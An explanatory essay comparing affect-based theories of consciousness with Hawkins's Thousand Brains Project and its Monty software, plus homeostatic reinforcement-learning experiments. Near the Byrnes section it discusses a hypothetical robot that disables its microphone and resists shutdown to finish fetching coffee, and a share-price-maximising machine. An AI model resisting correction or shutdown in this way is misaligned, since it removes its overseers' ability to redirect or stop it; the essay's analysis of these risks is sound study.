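A simple total of her needs would keep her eating in the smoke. Counting air tenfold gets her out, but it also makes her leave a merely stuffy kitchen while she is still hungry. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, make the general point that eight-tenths of overheating is not the same as eight-tenths of suffocation. An animal must meet each need in its own right, so its brain has to treat needs as separate categories that differ in quality, as weight and height do. Solms suggests that this is why hunger and suffocation feel different.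 *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) reports a similar view from Kevin Mitchell, that the signals need distinguishing qualities so that an animal doesn't mistake thirst for tiredness.

The table rules out fixed weights, but not every way of putting needs on one scale. A penalty that stayed low in stale air and rose steeply in smoke would give the right answer in both kitchens. Solms and colleagues accept that an agent must in the end compare its plans by a single number, and require only that it calculate that number from a model that keeps the needs separate. That is reasonable, but a car's dashboard also keeps fuel and engine temperature separate, so a further argument is needed to show that separate categories must feel like anything.

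In the theory, the brain next chooses one need to prioritise. Solms (2021), in *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, places this choice mainly in the periaqueductal grey, a small region of the midbrain where he says the signals of all the needs converge. A neighbouring region maps the opportunities around the animal. The choice depends on both the needs and the opportunities, which is why a lecturer may not notice a full bladder until the lecture is over. The animal feels the chosen need and acts on it deliberately, while reflexes and habits deal with the others.

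In the smoky kitchen, the woman's need for air takes priority, and she stops noticing her hunger. She has never been in a fire, so she has no routine to follow. She tries the hall, where the smoke is thicker. Her need for air rises from 4 to 6, and the feeling of suffocation gets worse. She turns back towards the garden door, the need falls to 3, and she feels some relief, even though she is still short of air. Her feelings depend on whether the need is rising or falling, so they guide her when she can't predict which way is safe. Once she is outside, her breathing becomes automatic again and she feels hungry again.

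This lets Solms answer the problem of dreamless sleep. A sleeper's routines for breathing and heartbeat are working, so no need has to compete for deliberate action. He also avoids Seth's difficulty with the woman whose estimated temperature is nearly normal but who feels very cold. For Solms, she feels the remaining error, which is large. His rule is less useful for predicting which needs people can feel. Lying down can help people whose blood pressure is too low, but they feel faint rather than short of pressure.

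### Precision and the formal claim

Solms and Friston express the theory in terms of free energy, which in this simplified form measures how badly a system's predictions are doing. For one prediction error, *e*, with precision ω (omega), it is:

F = ½ × (ω × e² − log ω)

The first part is the squared error, weighted by its precision. The second part prevents the system from eliminating all errors by setting their precision to zero.

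The system can lower F in three ways. It can act to change the signal, it can revise its prediction, or it can adjust the precision. Solms and Friston identify consciousness with the third. Their rule for it is:

rate of change of ω = ½ × (1/ω − e²)

Suppose the error is 2 and the precision is 1, so that F is 2. The rule lowers the precision until it reaches 1 ÷ 2², or 0.25, where F is about 1.19. If an action then halves the error to 1, the precision can rise back to 1, and F falls to 0.5. Solms and Friston write that "inferred precision is felt uncertainty". On their theory, the drop in precision is distress and the recovery is relief.

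In the theory, "uncertainty" means expected error, and the body's set points count as predictions that experience cannot revise. A diver who is sure that her air is about to run out has no doubts in the everyday sense, but she is not calm. Her uncertainty in the theory's sense is high, because running out of air would be a very large error.

In the equations, a worse shortage of air ends up producing a weaker response, a problem that the verbal theory avoids. The push to act is proportional to ω × e. In the example, it starts at 2 and falls to 0.5 once the precision has adjusted. With an error of 4, it would settle at only 0.25. Solms's verbal account has many precisions, one for each signal and each plan. As the woman loses confidence in the hall as a way out, the signals of her lack of air gain weight. That is plausible, but Solms and Friston combined all the errors to keep the equations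 simple, so the equations don't show how a brain would rank air above food.

Seth raises a different objection in *Mixed feelings about a hard problem*, his 2021 review of Solms's book. He welcomes the book's emphasis on the living body but notes that researchers usually associate precision with attention, which is not the same as consciousness. Solms and Friston had already discussed an experiment that separates the two. Paying attention to a striped pattern shortens its afterimage, while consciously seeing the pattern lengthens it. They attribute the first effect to precision at lower levels of the visual system and the second to precision at higher levels. This explanation fits the result, but a theory that lets precision vary separately at every level could have fitted the opposite result too.

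### Is consciousness in the cortex?

Most neuroscientists think the cortex is necessary for consciousness, a view Solms calls the "cortical fallacy", according to Closer To Truth's overview, *Solms's Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness*. He argues that people can see and learn without awareness, so the work of the cortex is not conscious on its own. It becomes conscious when arousal from the upper brainstem connects it with a feeling. The cortex then holds the situation steady while the person works out what to do, and her experience takes the form "I feel like this about that".

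His main evidence is that children born with little or no cortex laugh and cry in appropriate situations, and that damage to about two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem causes coma. Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, reply that most of these children have some remaining cortex, which may still function.

Unlike Damasio, Barrett and Seth, Solms holds that the brainstem can produce feeling without any cortex. As Ing and colleagues explain, Damasio thinks consciousness requires images from the cortex as well as feelings, and he includes two cortical areas, the insula and the anterior cingulate, in the system that produces the feelings. Barrett and Seth also give these areas a central role.

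If Solms is right, a machine modelled on the cortex alone, such as Monty, might recognise a cup, remember where it was and plan how to reach it, but it would feel nothing. Nothing would be good or bad for it, so its goals would have to come from somebody else. A larger or more accurate copy of the cortex would make it more capable but no closer to feeling.

Damasio's theory leads to the same conclusion, because the conclusion requires only that the cortex is not sufficient for consciousness. It does not depend on Solms's more controversial claim that the cortex is not necessary. The conclusion would fail if the brainstem only switched the cortex on, as a power supply switches on a television, because a computer already has a power supply. Solms rejects that comparison because electrical stimulation of the brainstem can cause sudden despair, whereas a power supply does not change the programme.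 Solms thinks engineers could add the missing function to the machine, but Damasio doubts that they could do so without something much like living tissue.

### Inherited or constructed emotions

Solms takes his view of emotion from Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotional behaviour in animals. Panksepp proposed that mammals inherit seven emotional systems: seeking, lust, fear, rage, care, play, and a system for panic and grief. Each has its own circuit and chemistry. Solms and Friston describe a fear circuit that runs from the amygdala through the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal grey and makes an animal freeze or flee. The circuit for panic and grief depends mainly on the brain's own opioids and makes a young animal cry and search for its mother. Animals inherit these responses but have to learn what to fear and whom to love.

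In Barrett's theory, by contrast, people inherit only a general capacity to feel good or bad, calm or agitated, and learned concepts turn this into fear or anger. She can accept that a rat inherits a circuit for freezing, but she objects to calling it a fear circuit, because freezing is a behaviour and fear is an experience.

Patients' reports do not settle the dispute. When surgeons stimulate deep parts of the brain, some patients describe intense emotions, which Solms counts as strong evidence that these circuits produce feelings. But the patients are adults who learned the words and concepts for emotions long ago. Barrett could say that the current produced strong unpleasant agitation and that the patient's brain used those concepts to make it into a particular emotion.

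Newborns would be a better test, since they have few concepts. If needs must feel qualitatively different to guide behaviour, as Solms argues, then hunger should already feel different from cold to a newborn. Yet a newborn cries for both, and a parent works out which need it has. A baby with one response to many needs could manage with Barrett's coarse feelings, at least until it had to choose between actions. Solms's argument is therefore more convincing for animals that must find their own food and shelter, and for hunger and thirst more than for anger.

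Solms also disagrees with William James, and to some extent with Seth. A person who sees a bear may have normal temperature, blood sugar and oxygen, and Solms and Friston say that her fear is not a reading of her body's present state. They still consider it a kind of homeostasis, in which running away corrects a signal of danger. This lets the theory cover grief and play, but it stretches the idea of need. If staying close to its mother counts as a need for a lamb, the lamb is regulating a distance outside its body, so a need-based account of emotion does not always require a bodily variable to regulate.

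### Ranking needs without feeling them

A critic can accept Solms's account of competing needs and still ask why it has to involve feeling. A program could keep separate scores for air and food, choose the more urgent need and track how its score changes. Some neuroscientists describe the brain in much this way. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of a book by Joseph LeDoux, notes that he describes nearly the same exchanges between body and brain as Damasio does, but without mentioning hunger, thirst or any other feeling.

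The objection is a form of what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem, which is to explain why any physical process comes with experience. Solms replies that Chalmers chose the wrong examples. He argues that some vision goes on "in the dark", without experience, so it makes sense to ask why the rest doesn't, but nobody can have a feeling without feeling it. That is true of anything we would call a feeling, but it doesn't show that the process that ranks needs is one, which is what the critic disputes.

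Solms and Friston concede that evolution might have found an unconscious way to do the same job, but they reply that many animals have legs even though animals can move without them. The comparison helps explain why feeling would persist once it had evolved. But there is no explanation of how ranking needs produces an experience, whereas anatomists can explain how bones and muscles move a body.

In a 2026 paper describing an artificial agent with three needs, Solms and colleagues argue more strongly that a system must have experiences if it can only infer its needs, keeps them in separate categories and selects one to act on. To support this, they imagine offering a drug that gives pleasure but no nourishment to two zombies, the philosophers' term for agents without experience. The first zombie detects at once that the drug is useless and stops seeking it. The second has a faulty sensor,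 keeps taking the drug and soon runs out of fuel. A conscious agent would be fooled for a while and then realize its mistake.

The critic has in mind an agent with imperfect sensors that calculates its own uncertainty, corrects its mistakes and feels nothing. Neither zombie fits this description, because the first has perfect information and the second cannot recover from an error. Solms and colleagues would say that the critic's agent is impossible, but their two examples don't show that.

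They also argue from a difference between colours and feelings. If someone's experiences of red and green were swapped, her behaviour might stay the same, but if her pleasure and pain were swapped, she would seek out injuries and soon die. They admit in a footnote that this shows only what a feeling must be like if the animal has one. They report that the philosopher Thomas Nagel goes further and considers a zombie with affect logically impossible. But according to Closer To Truth, he also thinks that no match between mechanism and experience explains why a system organised in this way must have a point of view.

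## Hawkins: a model of the world without needs

Jeff Hawkins agrees with Solms that a machine modelled on the cortex alone would have no goals of its own, and he is trying to build such a machine. Hawkins is an American engineer who designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer. He later turned to neuroscience, founding the research company Numenta and then the non-profit Thousand Brains Project. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He thinks the neocortex does most of this learning in mammals, while hunger, fear and aggression come mainly from other parts of the brain, which engineers don't need to copy.

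### One circuit, many copies

The neocortex is a folded sheet two or three millimetres thick that makes up about 70% of the human brain. Its regions have different jobs, such as seeing, hearing and speaking, but their circuits look much alike. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex grew large because evolution copied one unit, the cortical column, many times. On this view, every copy applies the same procedure to whatever signals it receives. In a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Hawkins estimates that a human brain has about 150,000 columns, each the size of a small grain of rice.

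Several facts support the idea. In blind people, areas that normally process vision often process touch or hearing instead, which would be hard to explain if their circuits suited only sight. The human neocortex also expanded within a few million years, which was long enough to make more copies of a unit but probably too short to evolve a new mechanism for each new ability. And people can learn to write software, which none of their ancestors needed to do. Hawkins accepts that regions vary. The visual cortex of monkeys and humans has extra layers, for example, but he regards them as refinements because dogs and rats see without them.

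Hawkins's own contribution concerns location. When someone picks up a familiar cup, she expects a particular sensation at each fingertip and would notice a chip in the rim. To predict these sensations, her brain has to track where each fingertip is on the cup, not just where it is relative to her shoulder. According to the Thousand Brains Theory, each column therefore has its own reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. It learns the cup as a set of features at locations, such as a thin edge in one place and a smooth wall in another. When the finger moves, the column uses the direction and distance of the movement to calculate the finger's new location on the cup, then predicts the feature stored there. Hawkins thinks columns do this with cells like the grid cells found in an older part of the brain, which help an animal keep track of its position in a room, even in the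 dark.

A single column with input from one fingertip could learn the shape of a whole cup, as long as the finger moved. Other columns would learn the same cup from other fingers or from the eyes, and the theory is named after these many overlapping models. The arrangement of features matters more than the features themselves. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024), in *The Thousand Brains Project*, point out that people readily see a face in suitably arranged fruit, but not in a random scatter of eyes, nose and lips.

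The theory has weaker support when it is extended from physical objects, such as cups, to other kinds of knowledge. Hawkins believes that reference frames also underlie mathematics, history and ideas such as democracy, because the brain areas that handle them look like those that handle touch. But he told The Jim Rutt Show that he has only parts of an explanation.

Hawkins's claim that one algorithm runs throughout the neocortex also has the least support in the areas where Barrett locates the control of the body. *Object Behaviors*, a page of the Thousand Brains Project's documentation, suggests that cells in a column's fourth layer represent the features of static objects. The areas that Barrett and Simmons think send predictions to the organs have little or no fourth layer, so they can't be running Hawkins's procedure in quite this form. The project says that its solution doesn't depend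 on getting the layers right, and Hawkins could add that engineers are free to leave those areas out, but neither point shows that those areas run the same algorithm.

### From a patch of surface to a movement

The project's software, Monty, is named after Mountcastle. To explain how it works, Clay and colleagues describe a camera that examines a cylinder, painted partly red and partly blue, one small patch at a time.

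The image of the patch first goes to a sensor module, which converts it into a standard message. The module calculates where the centre of the patch is relative to the body, which way the surface faces there, and in which directions it curves most and least. Every message must contain this location and orientation, along with a confidence rating between 0 and 1. It may also contain features such as colour, or temperature if the sensor works by touch.

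Here, "body" means only a common point from which all the sensors measure their locations. Clay and colleagues note that Monty could also run on several cameras in different parts of a room, or on a program moving through the internet. The "body" would then be an arbitrary point.

The message then goes to a learning module, the counterpart of a cortical column. The module stores a model of each known object as a set of points in three-dimensional space, with an orientation and features at each point. It has to work out which object the camera is pointed at, where on the object it is pointed, and how the object is rotated. Each combination of answers is a hypothesis. At the first observation, every stored point on every known object is a possible location. The orientation of the surface then narrows the object's possible rotations, usually to two for each point.

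After each movement, the module calculates where the camera would be looking if a given hypothesis were true. It compares the surface stored at that location with the one the camera detects. Shape can raise or lower the hypothesis's score by up to 1, depending on how well the orientations match. If the model has no surface near the expected location, the module subtracts 1. Other features, such as colour, can add up to 1 but never lower the score. A score can therefore change by −1 to +2 in one step.

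Suppose the camera sees red, moves up and sees red again, then moves right and sees blue. The surface is curved throughout. The table shows the scores of four hypotheses. It counts colour as the only feature besides shape and treats every match as perfect. The first look adds points only for colour, because the module has already used the shape to choose the possible orientations.

| Hypothesis about the starting point | First look: red | After moving up: red | After moving right: blue |
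|---|---|---|---|
| Red side of the cylinder, next to the blue part | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side of a red mug with the same curve | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Blue side of the cylinder | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Red side of the cylinder, at the top edge | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last hypothesis fails because it implies that the camera moved off the top of the cylinder into empty air. The mug hypothesis remains possible even though the camera saw blue and the stored mug is red. Clay and colleagues intend this, because a blue mug is still a mug. They admit that the rule only partly works, since the mug now ranks below the cylinder because it gained nothing for colour.

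The module decides when no other candidate's score is within a set percentage of the leader's. With a margin of 10%, another object would need more than 4.5 points to remain a candidate, so the module would choose the cylinder. With a margin of 30%, the cutoff would be 3.5 and the camera would have to keep moving to rule out the mug.

Monty can speed this up by using several sensors, each with its own learning module. The modules exchange hypotheses in a process called voting. Before a module uses another's vote, Monty adjusts it for the distance between the two sensors. For example, a vote that one finger is on the rim of a mug supports only hypotheses that put the other finger at the right place on the same mug. Votes contain no colours or textures, so a module for touch could in principle vote with one for vision.

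A learning module can also propose a movement. It lines up its models of the two leading candidates and finds the point on the first that is farthest from any part of the second. If the leading candidate is a mug and the runner-up is a can of soup, that point is on the handle. The module sends this location as a goal state, in the same format as every other message. The motor system, which has no model of mugs or cans, then moves the sensor there.

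Monty makes predictions and corrects them, much as the brain does in Seth's account of vision. But Monty adds up scores instead of calculating probabilities, and its programmers set the weight of each feature in advance, whereas in Seth's account precision can change from moment to moment.

### What Monty can do

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects, including cups, cutlery and boxes. The researchers first trained Monty on each object from 14 angles, giving it the object's name and orientation. Monty then had to identify an object and its orientation by moving a small field of view over the object's surface. Random guessing would have named the object correctly 1.3% of the time.

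| Test condition | Objects identified correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noisy sensors and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random errors in the sensed location, with a standard deviation of two millimetres. The all-blue test is the best evidence that Monty recognises objects by how their surfaces are arranged, because it could no longer use colour to tell them apart and many of them have similar shapes.

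Monty also learned quickly. In a separate test with a fixed camera and no added noise, it identified about half the objects in new orientations after a single view of each, and 88% after eight views. When it learned the objects one at a time, it forgot very little about the earlier ones, because a new observation changes only the model of the object it belongs to.

When Monty's sensor only followed rims and curves, as a finger might, Monty identified 95.6% of objects and took a median of 30 steps to reach a confident decision. When it could also move to the points that best distinguished its leading candidates, accuracy rose slightly, to 96.4%, and the median fell to 28 steps. Monty needed no rewards or extra training to choose these movements. Leadholm and colleagues compare this with the psychologist Edward Tolman's rats, which learned the layout of a maze without any reward.

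Tolman's experiments support Hawkins's central idea that a system can build a good model of the world before it has any use for one. They also show that an animal needs a reason to use its model. His rats learned the maze without a reward, but they wandered until food appeared in it and only then started taking the direct route.

Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains. In these tests, Monty examined one motionless object at a time in an otherwise empty space. It did not pick up objects or learn how they move, and it learned from labeled objects, although the researchers eventually want it to learn without labels.

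Since then, the project has worked on some of these gaps. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a video history, lists work on attention, planning actions and objects made of several parts. *Object Behaviors* proposes giving each learning module a second reference frame that stores changes instead of fixed features. A module could then learn how a stapler opens and recognise the same hinge movement on another object. When the project wrote that page, it had built only the part for static objects. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (May 2026), an outside proposal, criticises Monty for still discarding the order in which its observations arrive.

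By November 2026, Monty could also detect when its current hypotheses were doing badly. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026) explains that Monty tracks how fast the evidence for its best hypothesis is growing. If the growth stalls, Monty tries new hypotheses for a few steps. The software's term for this stall is "high prediction error".

### What Monty has to keep steady

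Monty predicts what its sensor will detect at the next location on an object. Its messages can include temperature, but only as a property of the object it is touching. Unlike the woman holding her tea, Monty has no model for judging its own condition from that signal.

Simple rules account for most of Monty's movements. The camera moves at random over an object it is trying to recognise and in a spiral over one it is learning. On the project's forum, a newcomer asked, *Does Monty Need a Motivation to Drive Model Learning?* Niels Leadholm, one of Monty's developers, answered that each module has a simple "motivation" of a kind, which is to learn about objects and recognise them. He suggested that without an outside drive, a module will by default try to predict what it is sensing, and will learn about it if the prediction fails.

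Some of these rules resemble bodily regulation. If the camera slips off the edge of an object, Monty reverses the last movement to bring it back, much as a drop in blood oxygen speeds up breathing. But contact with the object is not an essential variable in Ashby's sense, because losing it does not harm Monty.

Monty doesn't have to keep the score of its best hypothesis within any range, though this score looks more promising because it is internal and Monty moves in ways that tend to raise it. The score resets with each object, and if Monty is still undecided after 500 steps, the trial ends and Monty answers with its best guess. The newer check on the growth of evidence is the closest thing Monty has to homeostasis, because a fall in an internal quantity triggers a correction. But the correction affects only the quality of the guess, and Monty would keep running just as long if it never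 recognised anything.

Monty also separates forecasts from targets, whereas active inference combines them. Its hypotheses are forecasts that observations can count against, and its goal states are targets for movement. Monty never changes the world to make it fit a hypothesis.

The plans for larger systems do include needs. Clay and colleagues imagine a system in which the highest goal is an "innate requirement", such as a person's wish for more energy. One module would turn this into the goal of making a cup of coffee and pass that goal to a module with a model of the kitchen, which would call on another with a model of how the coffee machine works. Leadholm gives a similar example that starts with a module whose goal is to reduce mental fatigue. He thinks the brain's highest-level drives probably come from older structures such as the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, thirst and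 body temperature. In Monty, he says, a human programmer might set the highest goal instead.

In both examples, the goal has a purpose because a person is tired. Nothing in Monty gets tired, and a programmer's order for coffee would set off the same chain of goals whether or not anybody needed it. An engineer could put a measured bodily variable at the top of the chain, but that would leave open whether regulating it differs in kind from Monty's other predictions.

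The message format suggests that the design is far from modelling bodily needs. A message must give a location and an orientation, but it can leave out what is at that location. Blood sugar is almost the opposite, because its amount matters and it has no orientation. This fits Seth's contrast between the spatial character of vision and the good or bad feel of emotion. It doesn't prove him right, since the designers chose the format for recognising objects, and a programmer could easily add another format.

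### Why Hawkins leaves needs out

Hawkins left out needs on purpose. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he compares the neocortex to a map. A traveller can use a map to reach a town, and an army can use it to burn the town down, but the map has no goals of its own. He thinks the same is true of the neocortex, which can work out how to achieve a goal but has to get the goal from somewhere else.

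Hawkins illustrates this with a hungry person. Older parts of the brain signal that the person needs food, and the neocortex comes up with two places to find it, one reached by following a river and the other by crossing a field where tigers live. The neocortex represents the tigers without any alarm. The older parts associate tigers with danger and release chemicals that make the neocortex drop the plan to cross the field.

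Hawkins thinks the older parts of the brain cause trouble as well as supply goals. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he says that people are still animals who fight and compete for food, and he worries that this could destroy what they have learned about the universe. He hopes that intelligent machines will preserve that knowledge even if humanity dies out. His team is therefore not copying the amygdala, which contributes to fear and aggression, and he says that users must take responsibility for the goals they give the technology. He hopes that intelligence can leave behind the animal needs from which Damasio and Solms think a mind develops.

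Hawkins argues that people fear dying because evolution gave them that fear, and that a machine would not care about being shut down or taken apart unless its designers deliberately made it care. He adds that people lose consciousness every night when they fall asleep, and they don't usually mind.

Hawkins thinks an intelligent machine without needs may well be conscious and still be indifferent to what happens to it. Damasio and Solms would reject that combination because they derive consciousness from feeling.

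Hawkins divides the brain too sharply into old and new parts. Birds and reptiles have a pallium, a structure closely related to the neocortex, so the neocortex is not just a recent addition to a reptile's brain. The neocortex also does not work alone. Hawkins's theory takes the idea of grid cells from an older region, and his account of how people learn a moving object's behaviour uses the thalamus, deep inside the brain, to time the changes. These problems affect his anatomical claims more than his engineering, since a programmer can copy a clock or a coordinate system without also copying hunger.

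### Byrnes on the missing steering system

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says Hawkins first interested him in brain-like AI, divides the brain differently, into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system starts out with no useful knowledge and includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and several other areas. The steering system, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, pushes the learning system towards some plans and away from others.

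Byrnes accepts that goals are separate from intelligence, but he objects that a useful machine must have some goals and that supplying them is much harder than Hawkins makes it sound. For example, Hawkins hopes that robots will one day build a settlement on Mars, and those robots would need goals that lead them to build it rather than sit idle.

Suppose one of these robots is building a machine to make oxygen. The machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there isn't any. The robot's artificial cortex comes up with ideas for making some, and another part of the robot has to decide which are worth pursuing. If that part understands lubricants, it must be intelligent too, and it will need its own source of motivation. If it is simpler, it can only learn by association. It starts by rating the settlement as good, then gives a good rating to the oxygen machine because it helps the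 settlement, and so on back to the gear and the lubricant. Byrnes thinks the human brain has a mechanism like this. In a machine, he thinks it could go wrong if programmers choose a starting goal that doesn't express what they want, or if the ratings drift away from that goal as the machine learns.

Byrnes also argues that a system needs steering to think well. The prediction "I will move my arm" comes true whenever it makes the arm move, so its accuracy doesn't show whether moving the arm was a good idea. The same applies to "I will break this problem into smaller parts". A system that learned only by checking its predictions couldn't learn which methods of thinking were worth using again. Byrnes thinks it would need something like a reward to handle hard problems.

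Byrnes also disputes the claim about switching machines off, using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Imagine a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead and predicts that it will never fetch the coffee if it hears the new order, so it has a reason to turn off its microphone. By the same logic, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Any goal that it can't achieve while switched off gives it this reason, even if it has no fear of death.

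This is a strong objection to Hawkins's reassurance, but such a robot would still differ from an animal regulating its body. It would protect itself only in order to deliver the coffee, and would have no reason to stay switched on afterwards.

Hawkins could use Monty's design to answer some of the other points. Because Monty keeps its goals separate from its hypotheses, achieving a goal doesn't count as evidence for it. Monty can also choose a useful movement without a reward, by calculating which movement would best distinguish between its leading hypotheses. In a more advanced version, the models might supply the smaller goals. A module with a good model of the oxygen machine would represent the gear as one of its parts, and could infer that the gear needs a lubricant without having to learn a rating for that idea.

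That reply is plausible, but the published tests don't show that it would work for a long task. Leadholm and colleagues had not yet studied how Monty could coordinate actions that change the world. Its designers also built in a very small steering system, a preference for informative movements. This preference doesn't take into account what is worth finding out, so Monty would go on examining the cup even if the kitchen were filling with smoke.

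Hawkins could give a better reply by accepting that an intelligent machine needs a steering system but denying that it needs a body to look after. Byrnes's argument shows that a machine needs some standard for choosing between plans, but the standard can concern almost anything. One of his examples is a machine that runs a company and whose only goal is to raise the company's share price. This machine, which Byrnes thinks would be extremely dangerous, has no equivalent of hunger or a falling body temperature.

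## Giving machines needs of their own

A machine that runs a company to raise its share price pursues a goal set by the company's owners. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, criticize researchers who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because the definition doesn't specify whose goals they are. Man and Damasio propose that an intelligent machine should have an overriding goal of its own, to preserve itself, as living things do.

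Such a machine would need a body that could come to harm. Man and Damasio look to soft robotics, the building of machines from flexible materials, including electronic skins that locate damage and materials that repair themselves. A robot with such a skin could detect a tear and would have something to lose by ignoring it. Damasio doubts that a machine could feel without something much like living tissue, and these materials are closer to such tissue than steel is. He and Man expected the machines to have equivalents of feeling and to cope with a wider range of environments than ordinary robots can.

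### Reward as a fall in need

Five years earlier, two neuroscientists had worked out the mathematics for a learner with needs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Programmers usually tie the reward to something outside the learner, such as points in a game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, tie it to the learner's internal state. They start with a quantity that they call drive, which measures how far the body is from where it should be:

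drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the current level of a bodily variable, such as glucose or temperature, and h* is its set point. The constants m and n control how steeply drive rises as a deviation grows. The reward for an event is the fall in drive that it causes:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose energy has a set point of 100 and a meal adds 20. If m and n are both 1, drive is the distance from the set point. At an energy level of 60, the meal cuts drive from 40 to 20, so the reward is +20. At 95, the same meal raises energy to 115, so drive rises from 5 to 15 and the reward is −10.

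This simple version gives the same reward at 60 as at 80, although food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and m larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive for a single variable is the square of the deviation.

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Reward if m = n = 1 | Reward if n = 4, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | +20 | +1,200 |
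| 80 | 100 | +20 | +400 |
| 95 | 115 | −10 | −200 |

In the second version, one need also affects the value of satisfying another. If the animal at 60 is also 40 units short of water, the value of the meal falls from 1,200 to about 613. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that real needs compete this way, such as the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Because the value of a meal in this formula depends on every other need, Solms's objection to adding up needs with fixed weights doesn't apply directly to it.

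Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its reward also keeps its body as close as it can to its set points, provided that it counts later rewards for less than earlier ones. The simple version shows why this condition matters. An agent whose energy is at 60 could go to 80 and then to 100, earning 20 + 20 = 40. It could also let its energy fall to 20, return to 60 and then reach 100, earning −40 + 40 + 40 = 40. The second route brings it close to starvation but earns the same total, because the agent later makes up the loss. If each step's reward counts for only 90% as much as the one before, the safe route earns 38 and the dangerous one 28.4.

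The same rule can produce allostasis. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers gave animals alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. The alcohol made their body temperature drop on the first day, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers presented the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents learned to do the same, because warming up at the cue led to smaller deviations from normal temperature afterwards. These agents learned from experience, whereas in Stephan's simulation of allostasis the researchers supplied the forecasts.

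An animal has to judge whether food is worth eating before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that it estimates the food's effect on its body from taste and smell. This would explain why thirsty birds learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. The estimate can also be wrong, which on this theory is why animals like saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

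Under the theory, an agent has a reason to eat, but once well fed it has no reason to stay alive. An agent at its set point gets no further reward, whether it survives or not. If it repeatedly gets hungry and eats, its total reward is slightly negative, because each loss comes before the gain that cancels it. A programmer who wants the agent to avoid death has to add something else.

### A network that depends on what it recognises

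In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) thought that earlier "homeostatic" programs lacked real vulnerability. Programmers had designed those programs to keep a number within a range, but the programs worked equally well whatever the number was. Man and colleagues wanted a network whose ability to learn depended on what it was learning about.

They gave the network the standard task of recognising handwritten digits. The network adjusts its connections after each example, and its learning rate determines how large the adjustments are. "Ingesting" a digit from 0 to 4 lowers this rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raises it. At regular intervals, the network classifies a digit and calculates how ingesting it would change the learning rate. It then simulates two versions of itself, one with the new rate and one with the old, and compares them on recent examples. It ingests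 the digit only if the version with the new rate does better.

To simulate a changing environment, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that pictures of a nine might count as zeros. They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate was fixed and another whose learning rate drifted at random, running each 20 times. When the labels stayed the same, the fixed-rate network did slightly better. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or one for every 100 digits, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. It had raised its own learning rate to suit the conditions, though it was slow to lower the rate again when they became more stable.

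The experiment shows that a network benefits from adjusting its learning rate when the rules keep changing, but it is less clear whether being vulnerable helps. The researchers didn't test a network that ran the same check on recent examples but could change its rate without needing any digits. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the rate.

The published algorithm also makes the network less vulnerable than the description suggests. Man and colleagues say that a network that misidentifies a digit may mispredict how the digit will affect it. But in their pseudocode, the change in learning rate depends on the network's guess, not the true label. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, its learning rate rises as it would for an actual 8. By contrast, a person who eats a poisonous mushroom is poisoned even if they thought it was edible.

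### Agents that need each other

Some of the same researchers have asked whether machines with needs of their own would help others meet theirs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents whose energy was either high or low. High energy had a 10% chance of dropping at each step. Only one agent, the possessor, could reach food, and it could either eat it or pass it to its partner. If either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row, the run ended for both.

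A possessor whose drive depended only on its own energy rarely shared, whether or not it could see its partner's energy level. It learned to share only when the researchers added half of its partner's drive to its own. In a harder version, the possessor had to carry food across a grid and infer its partner's need from an outward expression. The pair lasted about 350 steps when the possessor could only perceive the need. They lasted 2,147 steps when the need counted towards the possessor's drive but it couldn't use the need to choose each action, and between 2,600 and 2,800 steps when the need counted towards its drive and it could also use the need to choose actions.

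The selfish possessor's failure to share also shows the problem with rewarding an agent only for reducing its drive. Its run ended when its partner starved, but it still didn't learn to keep the partner alive.

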